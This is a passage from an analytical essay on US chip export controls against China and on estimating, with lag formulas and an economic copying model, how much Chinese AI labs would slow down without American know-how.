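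Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. The Commerce Department had long advised that export rules didn't cover this, because a data centre that sells computing time doesn't send the customer any hardware (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In November, the department's export control bureau reversed that position with a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad to get around the chip controls (BIS, 2026).

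The new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Officials will decide on applications case by case, and the rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos.

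A lab with 750 chips would need about eight days to repeat the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning that turned DeepSeek's V3-Base into R1, and about five months to pre-train V3. All Chinese customers of a data centre share the limit, but each data centre has its own limit unless the operator has linked several into one system. A lab could therefore spread small experiments over unconnected sites, but it would find it very hard to split up a large training run. If data centres keep to the rule, it will probably restrict final training runs more than small experiments.

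Rented chips seem to have mattered more to China than direct purchases. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is roughly five to six times a year of direct sales at that quarter's rate. But the forecast may include chips for customers who aren't Chinese, since the rules also require licences for most shipments to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. Nvidia expects to lose no revenue, because other customers are waiting for its newest chips. If many of those customers are American, the compute gap will grow because American companies will gain chips as Chinese companies lose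 access to them.

Congress may tighten the controls further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would help officials find out where exported chips end up. None of the three was law in early December.

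The Chip Security Act may do little at first. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, read the version that a House committee passed in March and found that it gave the government up to a year to require any tracking. Data centre inspections were only one of several permitted methods, and they could be announced in advance, so a smuggler could move the chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, and Congress may have changed the wording since.

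### Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips

The AI Futures Project includes smuggled chips in its estimate that China has 15 percent of the world's total, but gives no separate number for them. It considers enforcement weak, noting that BIS had a budget of only $200 million. American officials are investigating a Singapore-based company for possible breaches of the export rules.

The most prominent accusation concerns Kimi K3. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (The Straits Times, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*). He published no evidence (Exame, *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções*, 2026). Nvidia and Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment (ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot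 used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Despite that last article's headline, Kratsios didn't claim to know that Moonshot had trained K3 on these chips.

Buying the servers would have broken American rules, but using chips in Thailand might not have, because the ban on renting came four months later. Morrison Foerster says some of the government's new statements about whether earlier rentals were legal are contestable. Whether Moonshot had the chips matters more for Chinese progress than whether it had them legally. If it did train K3 on them, K3's short lag partly reflects access to some of the best American hardware. A lab limited to H200s and Chinese chips might have been further behind, even with the same know-how.

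Huawei is the main Chinese supplier of AI chips. It shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman who opposes the three bills. The column gives no source for the figures. The number of chips is also a poor measure of computing power, because some Chinese chips are much weaker than others.

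The AI Futures Project thinks Huawei's best chips almost match Nvidia's H100. But at the time of its estimate, Huawei still made them from wafers (the silicon discs that carry the circuits) supplied by Taiwan's TSMC, despite American rules forbidding that supply. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC produced fewer working chips per wafer, and those chips performed worse. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and SMIC has none of them. Even with foreign wafers and memory, one large Huawei system needed about twice as much of both as Nvidia's equivalent. The AI Futures Project expects China to make large numbers of advanced chips on its own in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforces strict controls on equipment.

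### Did the controls create the gap?

Export controls can't explain the whole American lead. Google published the transformer in 2017 and OpenAI published its first scaling law in 2020, both before the United States restricted chip sales. Epoch AI's record of China's lag starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it doesn't show how far behind China would be without them.

The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. It also cites reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. Together, these figures imply that American companies bought about 6.4 times as much compute. If the controls had only raised prices, removing them would have left a fourfold gap, because American companies would still have spent four times as much. For a lab whose compute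 grows fourfold a year, paying 60 percent more amounts to a one-time delay of about four months.

That estimate probably understates the effect of the controls. Chinese companies may have spent less because they couldn't buy the chips they wanted at any price. The estimate also predates November's rule on renting, which could make compute much scarcer. But American companies are building data centres so quickly that the gap in compute could grow even without new restrictions. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, though smuggling and renting could slow its growth.

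China caused part of the shortage itself by keeping out the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. They outnumber the chips that Huawei shipped in China in half a year, and each is probably at least as powerful as one of Huawei's. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused the H200 even before Nvidia stopped shipping it.

Chinese executives describe compute as a serious problem, as Lin Junyang of Alibaba did at the Beijing conference in January. Tang Jie of Zhipu has warned that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening", which Epoch AI quotes in its discussion of compute. These statements carry some weight because company heads rarely like to admit that they are behind. But executives who want Beijing to let in more foreign chips have a reason to stress the shortage, and Tang's remark doesn't by itself blame the export controls.

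DeepSeek's success shows what a skilled lab can do with a large stock of chips. News reports put the cost of its model at $6 million, which made chips seem less important than people had thought. That figure is roughly what V3's final training run would cost at $2 per chip-hour. The AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion, presumably because it included the company's chips. DeepSeek bought many of those chips just before the export controls took effect, so later Chinese labs might find it harder to build a similar stock.

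Critics of the controls argue that scarcity helped China in the long run. DeepSeek, for example, might not have developed its designs for slower chips if it had had unlimited hardware. However, DeepSeek published many of its methods, and American labs can apply them to a much larger stock of chips. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both sides use the same method. For the slowdown factor, though, it matters more that DeepSeek's engineers learned to find such methods themselves. Scarcity may have made Chinese labs slower now but less dependent on American know-how.

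The former congressman in Townhall makes a similar argument about Chinese-made chips. He compares the controls with a law he voted for in 1998, which restricted exports of American satellites. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business. He thinks the chip controls have given Huawei the same opportunity. Huawei's growth fits his argument, but the Chinese government also wants independence from American suppliers and turned away H200s it could have had, so it might have supported Huawei almost as strongly without the controls.

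Satellite makers could also replace American parts more easily than China can replace TSMC and ASML. If the AI Futures Project is right about the 2030s, the controls will restrict Chinese research for several more years, even if they eventually speed up China's chip industry.

### When AI systems do the research

Until recently, a lab short of chips could partly compensate by hiring more or better researchers. That will become harder if AI systems take over more of the research, because a company's chips limit how many copies of its best model it can run. A lab with ten times as many chips could have ten times as many AI researchers and still run ten times as many experiments.

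Progress would speed up by much less than tenfold if the researchers had to wait for their experiments. The AI Futures Project's estimate for a thousandfold increase in researchers implies that ten times as many researchers would make progress about 2.9 times as fast with the same compute, if each tenfold increase has the same proportional effect. The leader would gain more than that because it would also have more chips for experiments. But it would have to divide those chips between running AI researchers and testing their ideas.

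If AI systems speed up programming and other work but not experiments, a shortage of chips also slows research by a larger factor. Suppose a project takes four weeks of programming and six weeks of waiting for experiments. An AI system that programs five times as fast cuts the total from ten weeks to 6.8, so the project goes about 1.5 times as fast. Six of those 6.8 weeks are spent waiting for compute. In the earlier example, if AI systems did the three months of other work instantly, both when chips were plentiful and when they were scarce, the slowdown factor would rise to five.

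Chinese labs can also use AI systems for research, but they would have to use their own if they lost access to American ones. The difference might be small for routine programming. It would be larger if American companies used their best models only internally, because Chinese labs would then have weaker assistants as well as fewer copies of them.

Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not dramatic. It expected that to change within a few years, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

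Test scores show no clear acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 160 for Fable 5 in June 2026. That is about 12 points a year, slightly below the average of 14 since September 2024. If research had accelerated strongly, the rate should have been well above that average. But Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models suggests a rate of 24 points a year since January 2026, so progress may have sped up recently. The scores also cover only released models, and American companies may have gained more from AI-assisted research on models they haven't released.

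## Calculating the slowdown

No leading American lab has ever stopped, and no Chinese lab has lost all access to American know-how, so a slowdown factor has to be calculated. Three calculations are simple enough to follow step by step. The first converts a slowdown factor into a growing lag, which testers can measure. The second derives a ceiling on the factor from the share of AI progress that comes from more compute. The third, and most ambitious, uses Gan's economic model to infer how much of a follower's progress comes from copying. The first two are rough arithmetic, not published results. Gan published his equations, but he calculates only the shares of progress, and converting those into slowdown factors takes one more step.

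### From slowdown to lag

Suppose a Chinese lab keeps pace with the American leader from seven months behind, roughly the measured lag. It then loses American know-how and becomes *s* times slower. Each month it makes only 1/*s* months' worth of progress while the leader still makes a full month's, so

lag after *t* months = 7 + *t* × (1 − 1/*s*)

| Slowdown factor | Lag after one year (months) | Lag after two years (months) | Progress made in two years (months' worth) |
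|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 24 |
| 1.4 | 10.4 | 13.9 | 17.1 |
| 2 | 13 | 19 | 12 |
| 3 | 15 | 23 | 8 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 26.2 | 4.8 |
| 17 | 18.3 | 29.6 | 1.4 |

If Campos's guess of more than two is right, the lag would pass 19 months within two years. Large factors are hard to tell apart from the lag, because even a lab that made no progress would be only 31 months behind after two years. By then, factors of 5 and 17 would produce lags less than three and a half months apart, and today's estimates of the lag already disagree by about that much. After one year without American know-how, the lag might show whether the factor was closer to 1.4 or 3, but not whether it was 5 or 17.

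The formula applies the full slowdown from the first day. If Chinese engineers' existing knowledge kept them at their old speed for six months before a slowdown by a factor of two began, they would be 16 months behind after two years instead of 19.

The formula also treats every month of American progress as equal. If American labs doubled their speed tomorrow and the Chinese lab carried on as before, the lag would stay the same for seven months, because the Chinese lab would still be reaching levels that the American labs had reached at their old speed. After that, the lag would grow by half a month every month, reaching 15.5 months two years after the speed-up. The formula would convert that lag into a slowdown factor of about 1.5, even though the Chinese lab hadn't slowed.

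### What Anthropic's forecast implies

The lag formula also works backwards, so it can turn the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic considers possible by 2028 into a slowdown factor:

*s* = *t* ÷ (*t* − growth in the lag)

The forecast dates from May 2026, so mid-2028 is about 24 months later. If the American lead grows by five months in that time, from seven to 12, China makes 19 months of progress in 24 months, which is slower by a factor of 24 ÷ 19, or 1.3. If the lead grows by 17 months, to 24, China makes only seven months of progress, and the factor is 24 ÷ 7, or 3.4.

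The lower figure hardly depends on the exact dates, but the upper one does. The factor is about 6.7 if the lead reaches 24 months by the start of 2028, but 2.2 if it takes until the end of that year. The factor also depends on the starting lag. If that lag is four months instead of seven, a 24-month lead in mid-2028 gives a factor of six.

The direction in which one counts the lead also matters. In the scenario that Anthropic hopes for, American labs release much better models in 2028 and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. This gap runs forward from the American release to the Chinese match, and it is longer than the lag if the follower has slowed down. To match a model from mid-2028, the Chinese lab must make 31 months of progress: the seven months it is behind now and the 24 that the leader will have added. Matching the model 12 months after its release would mean taking 36 months,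 a slowdown by a factor of 1.2, and matching it 24 months after would mean taking 48, a factor of only 1.5.

All these factors include the effect of the tighter chip controls that the forecast depends on. If chips accounted for half the growth, the range of 1.3 to 3.4 would shrink to 1.1 to 1.5. The effects of chips and know-how may not be fully separable. Anthropic argues that a lab needs a certain amount of compute to distill effectively. If so, losing chips would also deprive it of some know-how.

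Anthropic also expects American progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research. The example of the doubled speed shows that this alone could push the lag past 12 months, so the forecast is consistent with either a large loss of know-how or almost none.

### A ceiling from compute

A lab that gets part of its progress from more compute would keep that part if it lost American know-how. Let *c* be the share of progress that comes from compute, and *k* the share of the rest that depends on American know-how. What remains is 1 − *k* × (1 − *c*) of the present speed, so

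*s* = 1 ÷ (1 − *k* × (1 − *c*))

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, assumes that half of recent AI progress comes from more compute and half from better software. "Software" here means everything except compute, including data, fine-tuning and methods that let a model think longer before it answers. The paper uses this assumption to simulate AI systems taking over AI research, not to estimate China's progress. If it also holds for Chinese labs, their slowdown factor is at most two, and would reach two only if all their software progress came from America.

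| Share of progress from compute | A quarter of software progress lost | Half lost | Three quarters lost | All lost (the ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 |

Without American know-how, Chinese labs would surely lose less than 100 percent of their software progress. Epoch AI lists three ways a lab with little compute can become more efficient: improving its own algorithms and data, rebuilding what the leading labs have invented, or using their models. Chinese labs could still do the first, as they have with GRPO and their attention methods, and they could keep copying one another.

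Compute's share is harder to estimate. Anthropic writes that most gains in AI capabilities have historically come from using more compute, which would put the ceiling below two. The 80 to 90 percent that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute would put it between 1.1 and 1.25. But *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates software efficiency doubling every three months. At that rate, a lab whose compute grows fourfold a year would get four doublings a year from software and two from compute, so compute would supply a third of the progress and the ceiling would be three. Ho's older estimate of a threefold efficiency gain each year would put the ceiling at 1.8.

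The ceiling holds only if compute keeps contributing as much as before, and it may not. Using more chips well also takes know-how, and a lab that has to find its own methods would need to move compute from training to experiments. If its models fell behind, it might also lose customers and have less money for chips. If the lab lost all its software progress and compute contributed a fifth less than before, the factor would be 2.5 instead of two. If compute contributed only half as much, the factor would be four.

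A more basic problem with dividing progress into two shares is that the shares depend on each other. Anthropic notes that better algorithms are both a product of compute and a multiplier of it. Removing one therefore changes how much the other contributes. More compute spent on outdated methods may bring less progress than it used to, which would raise the slowdown factor. But growing compute would also help Chinese labs find replacements for what they had lost, which would lower it. I wouldn't treat a factor of two as a hard limit, though the slowdown could exceed it by much only if compute had become much less useful.

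### Copying that fades as the gap closes

Gan doesn't need to know how much of AI progress comes from compute. He starts from two things one could in principle observe: how far behind a follower is, and how long it would need to catch up if the leader stopped. His follower moves at

speed = *a* + *d* × gap

where *a* is its own research and *d* is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by copying. Copying therefore fades to nothing as the gap closes.

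Suppose the follower keeps pace with the leader from a distance *G*. Its speed is *a* + *dG*, and its lag is the distance divided by that speed, *G* ÷ (*a* + *dG*). Now the leader halts and the gap begins to close, quickly at first. Under this rule the sum of the gap and *a*/*d* shrinks by the same proportion every month. It starts at *G* + *a*/*d* and has reached *a*/*d* when the gap is zero, so it has to shrink by a factor of 1 + *dG*/*a*. Writing *u* for *dG*/*a*, the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt, and ln for the natural logarithm, gives

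catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *d*

Dividing this by the lag gets rid of the gap and of *d*, neither of which anyone knows:

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

The right side now depends only on *u*. A follower that copies nothing takes exactly as long as its lag to catch up, so the ratio is one. The more it copies, the higher the ratio. Given a lag and a catch-up time, the equation gives *u*, and the share of progress that comes from copying is *u* ÷ (1 + *u*).

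Gan does this for lags of four, six and eight months, each with a catch-up time of 12 months. The slowdown factor is the follower's present speed, *a* + *dG*, divided by the speed it would have alone, *a*, which equals 1 + *u*.

| Lag (months) | Catch-up time ÷ lag | Share of progress from copying | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 94% | about 17 |
| 6 | 2 | 80% | about 5 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 58% | 2.4 |

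The follower closest to the leader depends on it most, because all three followers need a year to arrive. One that is only four months behind and still takes 12 months must be very slow on its own.

According to the equations, a follower six months behind covers 2.5 months' worth of the gap in the first three months after the halt, then 1.7, 1.1 and 0.7 months' worth in the next three quarters. Its own research alone would cover 0.6 per quarter, so by the end of the year it has slowed almost to that speed. A halt in America would therefore slow China too. This possibility is behind the question in *America First* of whether the United States could slow AI everywhere without a treaty.

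In the fuller version of the model, Gan lets progress accelerate. Compute doubles every six months, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, and better models make research more productive. He chooses the remaining numbers so that the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. The follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month by copying and gets 81 percent of its initial progress that way, which gives a slowdown factor of 5.4.

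The slowdown factor falls from 5.4 as the follower's compute grows. Gan's equations imply that in its first year without copying, the follower would advance as far as the leader did in just under three months, an average factor of 4.1. It would end that year 15 months behind.

### Where the twelve months come from

Gan took both inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by the AI Futures Project about how the American government could slow AI development. The post estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, but it doesn't derive either number. The group wrote the post in less than a week and describes its proposals as unpolished.

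The lead matches the measurements, but the year is a judgment about something that has never happened. The AI Futures Project justifies it by saying that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. So the estimate already assumes heavy dependence on American know-how, and the model converts that assumption into a percentage without testing it. Gan acknowledges that his inputs are judgments and that the 81 percent is a result of the model, not a measurement.

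Small changes in the inputs have large effects on the factor:

| Lag (months) | Catch-up in 9 months | Catch-up in 12 months | Catch-up in 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8 | 17 | 39 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 9.3 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.2 |

Better measurements of the lag help somewhat. A lag of six to seven months and a catch-up time of a year give slowdown factors between 3.3 and 4.9. But a slightly different assumption, a catch-up time of nine months, gives 2.4 or less.

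*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* projects that China will need up to 11 months from the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to match it. This projection assumes that American labs keep working, so it can't independently confirm the one-year figure. If they had stopped when Mythos Preview came out, China would have had less and less to copy and should have needed longer than 11 months. The slowdown factor depends on how much longer, which the projection can't show.

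The factor also depends on Gan's assumption that copying fades in proportion to the gap. If a follower instead copied at full speed after the halt until it ran out of things to copy, the factor would depend on how much of the six-month gap it could copy. If it could copy half, it would cover that part in three months, and the other three months' worth would take nine months, a factor of three. If it could copy five sixths, the last month's worth would take seven months, a factor of seven. If it could copy nothing, the factor would be two.

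Two is also the lowest slowdown factor that fits a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time under any such rule, provided the follower's own research doesn't speed up in the meantime. The follower averages half its present speed over those 12 months, and it can't be faster on its own than when it still has something to copy. With the same catch-up time, the minimum is 1.5 for an eight-month lag and three for a four-month lag.

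### The same lag without copying

Gan shows that a follower with half the leader's compute would also stay six months behind if it copied nothing. In his model, compute doubles every six months, so the follower has the compute the leader had six months earlier. It repeats the leader's progress half a year later through its own research. If the leader stopped, the follower would catch up in six months, and its slowdown factor is one.

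Gan also calculates cases in between. All four followers in the table are six months behind the leader. The compute column gives the fraction of the leader's compute that would produce the follower's speed of research if the follower used it as well as the leader does. The slowdown factors follow from the shares.

| Compute equivalent to own research | Share of progress from copying | Catch-up time (months) | Slowdown factor |
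|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 | 5.4 |
| 7–8% | 61% | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 50% | none | 6.0 | 1 |

The follower in the first row, which Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, does only as much research of its own as the leader could do with a sixtieth of the leader's compute. By most accounts, the actual compute gap is far smaller. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States as a whole has about five times as much compute as China.

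If Chinese labs used compute as well as American ones, the model's rules would give a factor of 1.6 for a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute and 2.2 for one with a tenth. A factor of 5.4 would require either a far larger compute gap or Chinese labs getting much less research out of the same chips. Either is conceivable, given that Lin Junyang of Alibaba spoke of a gap of ten to a hundred times. But the lower figures make a factor of two seem at least as plausible as five.

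These figures depend on how much research slows down when compute is short, which is also uncertain. Gan assumes that a lab with a tenth of the compute does research 68 percent more slowly. AI researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 scenario estimated 40 percent, according to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Using their estimate lowers the factor for such a lab from 2.2 to 1.4. But they were guessing about their own work, and probably few of them had tried doing it with so little compute.

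The model also starts in the future, when AI systems can do all of a lab's machine-learning engineering. Members of the AI Futures Project give median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for that milestone. Gan applies judgments about 2026 to that later date. If American companies are keeping their best AI models to themselves by then, Chinese labs might have less to copy than the model assumes.

### Losing half of what they copy

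Security measures and a crackdown on distillation would probably reduce copying without ending it. Gan estimates that halving the rate of copying would lengthen the catch-up time by 2.9 months, from 12 to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would add 1.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity would add 1.3. He uses less copying as a stand-in for better protection of algorithms, and the other two changes as stand-ins for chip controls. He doesn't estimate what any of these measures would cost or whether they would work.

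Halving the copying would at first slow the follower by a factor of about 1.7, since it would keep all the progress from its own research and half the progress from copying. If the leader kept advancing, the gap would widen and give the follower more to copy. In the simpler version of the model, where speeds are constant, the follower's lag grows from six months towards 12, and then it keeps pace with the leader again. After two years it would be almost 11 months behind. The lag formula gives nearly 16 months because it assumes that the factor of 1.7 lasts.

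If copying works the way Gan assumes, a partial loss of know-how lengthens the lag but slows development only temporarily. A lasting slowdown requires the copying to stop altogether or to keep getting harder. The assumption may overstate how much a wider gap helps the follower. A wider gap gives it more to learn from papers and products, but doesn't help a lab that can no longer get any answers out of Claude.

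### Why the ceiling and the model disagree

If half of Chinese labs' progress comes from compute, and they would keep that half without American know-how, their slowdown factor is at most two. Gan's model gives a factor of five in its central case because it counts compute only as part of the labs' own research, and all of that research supplies just 19 or 20 percent of their progress.

Both can't be true of the same lab. According to Gan's formula, a follower that made half its progress by itself and trailed by six months would catch a halted leader in 8.3 months. The disagreement is over whether China would need about eight months or about 12. If the lag were eight months, the same follower would need 11 months, close to the AI Futures Project's figure of a year, and the disagreement would nearly disappear.

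Part of the difference could be real rather than the result of bad inputs. Some of the progress that seems to come from compute would also be lost without the know-how, because the lab would have to use more of its chips for experiments, so the true ceiling is probably above two. But the model's five rests only on an unexplained estimate of a year, and it implies that Chinese labs are much worse at research than their compute and published methods suggest.

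Gan's factor of five and the ceiling of two both fit the last of the four meanings of "without American know-how", a world with no American leader. Under its own assumptions, the ceiling is the most extreme form of that case, because it is calculated by removing every software improvement. The factors drawn from Anthropic's forecast best fit the loss of leaks and distillation, but they also include a loss of chips.

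Gan's model can't estimate the effect of losing leaks alone, or of losing leaks, distillation and American publications while American products remain visible, because it combines every route into one rate of copying. The formula behind the ceiling can handle these cases, but it needs the share of software progress that the lost routes supply, which nobody has measured in either case. If compute supplied half of all progress and leaks supplied a tenth of software progress, losing leaks would slow Chinese labs by a factor of 1.05. With the same share for compute, if leaks, distillation and publications together supplied three fifths of software progress, losing all three would slow the labs by a factor of about 1.4.
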